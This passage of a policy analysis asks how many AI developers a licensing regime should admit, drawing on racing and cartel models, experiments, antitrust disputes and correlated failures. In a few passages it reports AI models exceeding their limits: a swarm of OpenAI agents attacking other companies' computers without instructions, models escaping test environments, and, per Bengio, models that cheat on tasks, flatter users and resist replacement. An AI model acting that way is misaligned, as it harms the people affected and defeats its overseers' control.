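The result also depends on who the newcomer is. Polborn adds rivals while leaving the strongest desire to win unchanged. But if a regime has two licensees with π = 0.1 and admits a third with π = 0.5, the risk rises from 6.7 to 22 percent when α = 3. Each additional licence is another chance of admitting a reckless developer, and one such developer is enough to raise the risk. Even with cautious licensees, the model always has a second equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible. If α is high enough, that is the only equilibrium, and adding rivals does not help.

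### A prize for arriving early, and a hazard that all share

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the speed of AI research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own computing power and decides what share to devote to making its AI models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous AI models arrive.

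A catastrophe at any developer destroys what every developer has at stake. If none occurs, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

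Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard if every developer delayed. Suppose that all developers are moving at the same speed and one considers finishing a month sooner. It runs only one of N frontier projects, so it adds V/N to the hazard. It gets its payoff a month earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate r. Its odds of winning the prize also improve, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of everything at stake, which is not the same as Polborn's π. The developer stops speeding up when cost and gain are equal:

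V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives the condition

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it would cut the hazard by at least that much. With three developers, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. About 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from each developer ignoring the part of the hazard that falls on its rivals, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The same formula gives the figures for other numbers of developers.

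| Developers | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third developer adds 22 percentage points of risk, the fourth adds six, and the fifth adds none. The hurdle keeps rising with the fifth, but risk doesn't, because developers have already moved all the computing power they can into research. On these numbers, a regime with four licensees would add little risk by admitting a fifth, but would reduce risk a great deal by cutting back to two.

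However, the numbers rest on a scenario. Four of them come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published in August 2026. In its example, three companies going at full speed take a year and a half to get through takeoff, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Regulation based on risk assessments would cut that chance to about 40 percent. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger.

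Gan then assumed that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research and that the prize was half of everything at stake, and chose κ so that the first assumption held. The 75 percent for three developers is therefore an input. The model adds only an estimate of how much the risk changes with N, and that estimate depends heavily on κ. If the contest is half as decisive, the risk with three developers is 49 percent, lower than the baseline risk with two.

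Some of the race model's assumptions are open to dispute. It assumes that 55 percent of a developer's computing costs go to something other than serving paying customers, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reports that one frontier developer's accounts put this share at 73 percent or more. The race is also milder if the technology is less dangerous. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk, the hurdle for three developers drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ can produce the race that Gan describes. Surveys of AI researchers give a median chance of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, although an estimate that assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

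The treatment of hazard matters most for N. In the baseline, the total hazard at a given speed is the same for any number of developers, so each carries one Nth of it. This is a convenient way to isolate the effect of rivalry, but a fourth developer does not really make the first three less dangerous. Gan also tries fixing the hazard of each developer at its three-developer level. The condition becomes

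V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB)

With the baseline prize, the hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each developer now races hardest when there are three, and slightly less hard as more join. Total risk still rises with every addition from one developer to five, because the extra projects add more hazard than is removed by each developer racing slightly less hard.

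### Why the answers differ

The table shows the risk of catastrophe in several settings, including some that follow from the published formulas. The percentages depend on invented inputs, so they can't be compared between rows, and only whether the risk rises or falls along a row is meaningful.

| Model and setting | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no information, e = µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |
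| Armstrong and colleagues, public information, e = µ = 1 | 67% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, private information, e = 0.5, µ = 6 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Polborn, small prize (π = 0.1, α = 3) | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Polborn, large prize (π = 3, α = 3) | 47% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| Gan, baseline | 53% | 75% | 81% | 81% |

Much of the disagreement is over how much of the danger added by its own risk-taking a developer counts. In the no-information race of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that skimps on safety suffers for it only if it wins, so it counts one Nth of the added danger. Developers in Gan's baseline also count one Nth, but because each carries that share of the hazard. In Polborn's model, a developer that takes more risk than its rivals raises the risk for everyone, including itself, by the full amount, so a larger field does not reduce the danger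 it counts.

Polborn's and Gan's models are more similar than they look. With the hazard per developer held fixed in Gan's model, the contest part of the hurdle depends on N exactly as Polborn's A does, with Π/B in place of π. Gan's baseline prize is three times B, and at π = 3 racing in Polborn's model also peaks at three developers. The models still disagree about total danger. In Polborn's, a third developer with the same x as the first two adds no danger, because all their products turn catastrophic at the same threshold, whereas in Gan's every extra project adds some hazard of its own.

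A licensing regime would have several licensees selling products at once, which fits these two models better than a race with a single winner. Whether the shared threshold is realistic depends on the source of the danger. If every developer uses a training method that produces AI nobody can control, one more developer adds little risk. If the danger comes from carelessness at individual laboratories, each additional developer adds some risk, even if its entry doesn't make the others race harder.

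All three models also assume that developers believe their own restraint makes a difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies a race between two players who both suffer the catastrophe, whoever causes it. A player deciding whether to wait faces the same possible ruin either way, so the size of the ruin doesn't affect the decision and fear of catastrophe restrains nobody. If licensees think like this, Polborn's reason for preferring three developers to two no longer holds, because it relies on each developer fearing the risk it would add.

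### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, every new developer brings its own computing power, so four developers have twice as much as two. That assumption may not hold under a licensing regime that limits the total number of chips, or in an industry where firms compete for the same few engineers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's total resources constant and lets each firm divide its share between speed and safety. In this model, splitting those resources among more firms moves some of them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

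Polborn thus has one paper in which additional rivals can reduce recklessness and another in which they increase risk, but the two make different assumptions. In the earlier paper, every developer has a product to sell, and restraint weakens that product but uses no resources. In the later one, firms are trying to be first, and safety uses resources that could have gone into speed. Frontier developers face both situations. Refusing to let an AI model act on its own is restraint of the kind in the earlier paper, while a large programme of safety research takes chips and staff away from the next AI model.

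Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for each firm. Firms keep racing even above that number. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend part of the increase on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers see a case for limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A regime that licensed only two developers but kept them short of computing power might therefore lose some of the safety it gained by limiting their number.

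### What experiments add

Experiments with people support the idea that rivalry changes how much risk a developer takes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between slow, safe development and fast, unsafe development. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, or if they were behind. If frontier developers behave the same way, licensing more of them could lead to more unsafe development, because more would be behind the leader. But each race had only two players, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

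Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran a version with three, four and five players, all of them AI models. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the unsafe option 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The newer GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time at every size. Neither model raced steadily harder as the number of players grew.

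The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of players, as Pham and colleagues acknowledge, because changing that number also changes the payoffs. Each round has a fixed benefit of 4 to share, and playing safe costs each player 1. If everybody plays safe, each player gains 0.33 a round in a three-player game but loses 0.2 in a five-player game. The instructions mattered far more than the number of rivals. Among the models tested across the full range, telling a model to be bold instead of cautious raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate check of comprehension, a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time. A model's choices in such a game are therefore weak evidence about how companies would behave.

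### Rivals that compete on safety

All three models leave out the fact that developers can sometimes win customers by being safer. Businesses do not want an AI that leaks their data or deletes their files, and they can switch to another developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that safety is hard to separate from product quality, and that fierce competition should lead developers to spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since liability and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome. More licensees would strengthen this pressure by giving dissatisfied customers more alternatives.

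This reply is much weaker for the disasters that licensing is mainly meant to prevent. A customer who switches to a more careful developer gets a more reliable product but is no safer from a catastrophe that a careless developer causes, so customers have little reason to pay extra for that kind of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safe AI may be profitable if customers or regulators demand it, but warns that a race can distort that calculation.

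A regulator could create the missing demand for safety. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit on risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which outside assessors would enforce. A company with strong evidence of safety could then develop faster than one without it. Companies would have a reason to adopt safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient, and competition would push them towards safety as well as speed. The group admits that such assessments are subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors. With more licensees, more companies would apply this pressure, though each would probably object if the assessors favoured another.

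Simply requiring more safety work does less. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, three racing developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, less than it would have if they had kept to their old speed. Going from three developers to two without any new safety requirement lowers the risk by almost the same amount.

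### What changes if the licence limits speed

A regime could make N matter less by making victory less valuable, without limiting speed directly. If arriving early did not affect who won the prize, the hurdle in Gan's model would be only Nr, or 0.5 percent a month for two developers and 1 percent for four. The risk with three developers would drop from 75 to 12 percent. Tan proposes a similar arrangement, in which the winner shares part of its gains. Gan also finds that racing stops if all developers publish their discoveries about capability at once, because nobody can then get ahead. A licensing regime could hardly adopt this, since publication would also give the discoveries to everyone who lacks a licence.

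A common rule on speed removes the effect of N on racing altogether. Suppose the rule sets one research share for all licensees, at the level that is best for them jointly. They all finish at the same time, so speeding up together wins nobody the prize, and together they bear the whole hazard to their stakes. Gan's condition becomes

V = r

which does not contain N. In the baseline, the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent a month, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is about 6 percent, with two licensees or with five. The other models behave in the same way if a rule fixes the choice that developers would otherwise make for themselves. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a compulsory safety level s gives a risk of 1 − s for any number of teams. In Polborn's, a binding limit on x gives the same risk for two developers as for ten.

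N can still matter for other reasons. If every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, as in Gan's alternative version, ten licensees are more dangerous than two at the same speed, and the best common speed is lower. Each licensee would also still gain by secretly exceeding the common speed. In Gan's baseline this temptation grows with N, so a larger group makes verification harder. But a regime can respond to these accident and enforcement problems with stricter safety rules or more inspectors.

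The racing argument for a small N is therefore strongest where the licence lets developers choose their own pace, as the White House Accord does. On Gan's figures, a regime that checked its licensees' safety work but didn't limit their pace would face a 53 percent risk with two licensees and 81 percent with four. If the regime set the pace and could enforce it, racing would not be a reason to choose two licensees over four.

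## Whether licensees can agree to slow down, and how many is too many

Even without a common rule on speed, licensees might each agree to go slowly for as long as the others do. In most of the racing models, developers choose their speed or level of care only once. Over several years, however, developers can watch one another and respond, and fear of the response may stop them from cheating. Economists know this problem best from cartels, whose members have to rely on the threat of a price war because no court will enforce a price-fixing agreement.

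### Patience and the speed of detection

Suppose n equal rivals have an agreement that earns them a total profit of 1 in each period, so each gets 1/n. A rival that cheats takes the whole 1 for one period. The agreement then collapses, and competition leaves everybody with nothing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a profit of 1 next period. Keeping the agreement is worth

1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + … = 1/(n(1 − δ))

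and cheating is worth 1. Nobody cheats if the first is at least as large as the second, which gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two rivals need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5 to sustain an agreement, three need 0.67 and five need 0.8. The threshold rises because each new member reduces what a loyal member earns, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

A period in this model is the time the other developers take to notice the cheating and respond. If future profits lose value at a rate of ρ a month, because developers are impatient or the business may not last, then δ = exp(−ρT) for a response time of T months. The agreement holds if T is no more than ln(n/(n − 1))/ρ.

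| Equal rivals | Lowest δ | Slowest response that works, ρ = 3% a month | Slowest response that works, ρ = 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 23 months | 6.9 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 13.5 months | 4.1 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 7.4 months | 2.2 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.5 months | 1.1 months |

A regime can therefore license more developers if inspectors catch cheating faster. Ten licensees could sustain the same agreement as two if the response to cheating came between six and seven times as quickly.

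Unequal shares make agreement harder. A licensee with a share s of the profits needs a δ of at least 1 − s, so the smallest licensee is the most tempted to break the agreement. If two licensees have 90 and 10 percent, the smaller one needs a δ of 0.9, the same as each of ten equal licensees would need. The effective number of licensees in this case is only 1.2, which understates how hard agreement is.

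### From cartels to AI developers

A developer that breaks a speed limit will rarely capture the whole market, because customers do not all switch at once. If cheating gains a developer G, as a fraction of one period's total profit, the condition for the agreement to hold becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/(nG). At G = 0.5, five rivals will keep the agreement with a δ of only 0.6, and two will keep it however impatient they are. A regime can lower G by fining developers that cheat.

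However, cheating may give a developer a lasting lead, while a cartel member that cheats gains for only one period. If a few months' head start decided the contest, there would be no later chance to punish the cheat, so even two very patient licensees could not trust each other.

Developers' threat to punish cheating by racing is less believable than firms' threat of a price war. A price war costs the firms some profit, but racing may bring on the catastrophe that the developers agreed to avoid. A better punishment is for the licensing regime to withdraw the cheat's licence while the others carry on slowly. This works only if governments are willing to do it to their own companies.

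False suspicions of cheating also make a larger group harder to hold together. Suppose each licensee has a 5 percent chance a year of wrongly appearing to have cheated, and one such mistake ends the agreement. The chance that the agreement lasts three years is 74 percent with two licensees, 46 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a regime with many licensees should investigate before it punishes and keep its early penalties mild.

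### When two firms will pace themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University present a model in which the danger itself gives firms a reason to hold back. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

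Firms that race always go at full speed. Firms that pace themselves move along the safety threshold together, at speed g. If one is ahead, it may have to wait while the other catches up. Which of these outcomes is stable depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
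- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

Below the lower cutoff, both firms make more money by racing together than by pacing together, even allowing for the disaster, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. Outsiders might badly want them to, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best to race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing at once. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

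Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which use α = 2 and β = 1, give a sense of how much danger this takes. If the unit of time is a year, the profits of two racing firms grow 2.7-fold annually. If the hazard is also constant above the threshold, the cutoffs correspond to a 39 and a 63 percent chance of disaster a year when safety advances at half of racing speed, and to 10 and 18 percent when it advances at nine-tenths. Firms that care only about profit would thus keep racing at risks most people would find intolerable, unless safety research nearly kept up. Faster safety research helps because firms give up less growth by slowing to its pace.

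Pacing also depends on what each firm can see of its rival's work. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival does not know the model exists. A firm can race unseen for the length of the lag and keep the lead it builds. Between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough, and the more dangerous racing is, the longer the lag can be. With half-speed safety, a constant hazard and their discount rate of 3, their formula gives a maximum lag of about one month at a hazard of 0.6, two and a half months at 0.7 and seven months at 0.9. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag.

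The model has only two firms, so it cannot show directly how many are too many. But if every firm saw its rivals' progress instantly, the threat to race in response should work as well with five firms as with two, because no firm could get a head start by cheating. The cartel condition can also hold for any n when T is close to zero. Adding firms therefore makes restraint harder mainly because detection takes time.

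### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Calls for a slowdown had been growing inside the companies for months. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers had signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow down. The signatories said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (text reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) soon described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The situation is more hopeful in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, where a firm that can see its rival pacing has no reason to race.

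*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a plan with three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Last, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without instructions, attacked the computers of other companies, including Hugging Face. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, but ruled out a halt to training.

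Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this part of the plan, because evaluators who report on internal models shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh name METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator.

The model fits less well with Amodei's promise that developers could take this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In the pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it catches up, and the leader lets it. An agreement that freezes everyone in place would keep the followers permanently behind, which gives them more reason to break it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and objected to letting the industry police itself. The problem is worse internationally.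 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the US Treasury's view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A licensing regime with one leader and four followers would need to let the followers catch up under a higher speed limit or compensate them in some other way.

By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would not need to trust each other under such a law, though countries still would.

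### Laboratory markets and races

Experiments suggest that unspoken restraint breaks down quickly as a group grows. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had participants run firms in markets with two to five sellers. The same firms met over many rounds but could not talk. Each round, every firm chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. In a simple market of this type, fully cooperating firms together produce half as much as they would under perfect competition. If n firms each consider only their own profit in the current round, they produce n/(n + 1) of the competitive amount, which is two-thirds with two firms and five-sixths with five. Some pairs managed to cooperate. Groups of three produced about as much as firms that consider only the current round would. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some came close to perfect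 competition.

This is the most direct evidence about numbers, and it is discouraging for a regime that relies on its five licensees to restrain themselves without an agreement. It is less informative about an explicit agreement, because participants who held back in the experiment had no protection except the threat to produce more themselves. Licensees could talk, sign contracts and admit inspectors, and one that cheated could lose its licence.

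*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a two-player race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

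Both players gain from mutual restraint, but each has a strong incentive to break it. In a race of nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 27 points each if the maximum risk is 60 percent, and 7 if it is 90 percent. As in the cartel model, a small breach takes almost everything. A player who makes a single unsafe choice against a rival who makes none wins the whole prize, and can expect 103 points at the lower maximum risk or 99 at the higher.

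The researchers had predicted that greater danger would restrain the players, but it did not. The rate of unsafe choices was no different at a maximum risk of 60 percent than at 90, and a separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who would be unsafe. The tendency to copy a rival was much clearer. In data from 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 to 90 percent higher after the opponent had made one. The effect of falling behind was less certain, and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had planned neither analysis in advance. Still, copying matters for an agreement because it can spread a breach as well as deter one. If licensees behave like these players, one that visibly cheats could start a race among the rest before inspectors have dealt with the breach.

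Pham and colleagues had language models play the same two-player race as the people. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Models with similar averages could also be following different rules. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of both people's and Claude Sonnet 5's choices, but it gave almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's.

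In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which resembles how people respond to falling behind. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano. The study had no matching two-player races, so it cannot show whether restraint among language models breaks down with three players, as it did among people in the market experiment. It does suggest that companies should not leave decisions about an agreement to AI agents unless someone has tested how those agents treat a cooperating rival.

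Games like these can reveal mechanisms that a regime should plan for, such as copying a rival, but they cannot establish a maximum number of licensees. The stakes for participants are small, and in the race experiment unsafe choices hurt only the winner, whereas a real catastrophe would also hit careful developers. Unlike the participants, companies have boards, lawyers and investors. Governments can make promises that bind a company for decades, but they can also break those promises because of an election or a war, which no laboratory includes. Still, the market result gives a reason to expect that a regime with four or more licensees will need an explicit agreement and inspectors, while one with two might need less.

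### When agreement becomes collusion

The conditions that help licensees agree to slow down also help them agree to overcharge. A slowdown can also be profitable, because companies that stop trying to outdo each other spend less on research while their customers keep paying. Licensees who set their own pace might therefore choose one slower than safety requires.

The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and Amodei's essay led to a lawsuit under it within a week. Four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs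 allege that subscribers would get less for their money (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They do not oppose safety rules but want governments to make them (Open Magazine, *AI Safety or Collusion?*). No court has upheld their allegations.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Lawyers disagree about whether an exemption is needed. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety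 work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a joint slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

Whether antitrust law allows licensees to cooperate probably depends on what they do together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists forms of cooperation that include testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, and pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. It also lists four antitrust concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets, and exchanging commercially sensitive information. An agreed pause restricts output by design, while reporting an accident need not. Legal uncertainty alone may deter companies from cooperating, even where the law would allow it.

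A licensing regime could avoid much of this difficulty by having public authorities limit how fast licensees may develop AI. Licensees could then comply without making an agreement with their rivals. Each state would still have to ensure that its own competition law allowed any joint work the regime required, because an American exemption would not protect a licensee from the European Commission.

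Pacing works best when rivals can see each other's internal progress, but the same information can also help them coordinate their products and prices. Publishing only an industry average would not help much, because with two licensees each could use its own figure to work out the other's, and with five nobody could tell from the average who had cheated. Inspectors could instead keep each licensee's figures confidential and announce only breaches of the limit. Licensees would then learn that a rival had cheated without learning what it planned to sell, but they would have to trust the inspectors to find breaches quickly.

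## One developer's accident and one developer's loss

Even if every licensee obeys a speed limit, one of them could still make a mistake or go out of business. Licensing more developers adds to the number that could cause a catastrophe, but also to the number that could carry on if others failed.

### The two sums

Suppose that over ten years each licensee has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, and the regime has a chance q of losing it. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one licensee causes a catastrophe is

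1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the regime loses all of them is

q^N

The table uses illustrative values of p = 2 percent and q = 20 percent, since nobody has measured either. The last column allows for common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables or corrupts several licensees together. If a fifth of q comes from such causes, each licensee has a 16 percent risk of its own and all share a 4 percent risk. The chance of losing all of them is then about 0.04 + 0.16^N.

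| Licensees | At least one causes a catastrophe | All lost, independent failures | All lost, a fifth of q shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.03% | 4.0% |

Each new licensee adds almost two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. When licensees share some causes of loss, the second licensee cuts the risk of losing every licensee by 13 points and the third by two, while the fourth and fifth together cut it by less than half a point. If half of q were shared, nearly all the gain would come from the second licensee.

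Whether another licensee is worth having depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing every licensee. On these figures, a second is worth having if a catastrophe would be less than about seven times as bad, a third only if the two would be about equally bad, and a fourth only if a catastrophe would be less than a fifth as bad. Losing every licensee might leave the world with only last year's AI, which is far better than a catastrophe. Redundancy is therefore a weak argument for a third licensee, unless the world would be in serious danger without a working frontier developer.

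Both calculations also assume that p stays fixed as N grows, although racing may raise it. If the regulator admits the most careful applicants first, each later one would be riskier. But licensees that divide a fixed stock of chips may each do fewer dangerous training runs. Accidents can also have common causes, such as a flawed training method that every developer uses. The number of licensees matters less in both calculations when they have more in common. For example, if half of p comes from shared causes, five licensees together run a risk of about 5.9 percent instead of 9.6.

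### Whether developers share flaws

Most frontier developers rely on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island could cut off supplies to nearly all of them. Developers also train their models in similar ways. Bengio describes two stages of training in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). A model first learns to imitate human writing, then learns by trial and error, with rewards for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Bengio suggests that these methods explain why models flatter users, cheat on tasks and resist replacement, and that this behaviour could worsen as models become more capable.

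If Bengio is right, every developer that trains models this way has the same underlying problem. The escapes from test environments at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI fit this explanation, although three companies could have similar accidents for separate reasons. If there are several developers, they can at least learn from each other's accidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two outside research firms published technical reports in August on the July attack. Other developers could then look for the same fault in their own systems.

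*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also compared models' mistakes, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. On the other, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

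Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. The simulation has a floor much like the 4 percent in the table, because adding firms eventually does little for applicants whom most models reject. But some of those applicants were probably poorly qualified, and good independent judges would have rejected them too.

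The same objection applies to the leaderboard results. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that most of the excess agreement disappeared once they allowed for some questions being harder than others. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, this method treats the questions it affects as hard and finds no shared flaw. OpenAI's models seemed barely correlated when analysed alone, but looked more alike as the researchers added other companies' models. From the first analysis, the researchers could not tell whether OpenAI's models were independent or too alike for the test to work.

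Models from different developers also make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about real events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that level, averaging three models' forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. Some of the correlation must arise because surprising events make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Spiro cites a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

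None of these studies measured dangerous behaviour, so we cannot infer from them what fraction of p or q is shared. But they make full independence hard to believe, and a fifth may be too low. A regime could ask its licensees to use different training methods. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that equally accurate models can give conflicting answers in individual cases, but that standard training often does not produce this diversity unless developers aim for it.

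### Losing a licensee, and daring to revoke a licence

A regime can lose a licensee in several ways. The company may go bankrupt, or saboteurs may destroy its data centres. If thieves copy its models, the company still has them, but the regulator may have to suspend it until its security improves. A government or a faction inside the company may capture it. It would then still count towards N but no longer work for the same people. Its engineers may discover a flaw that makes all its models unsafe to use, or the regulator may revoke its licence.

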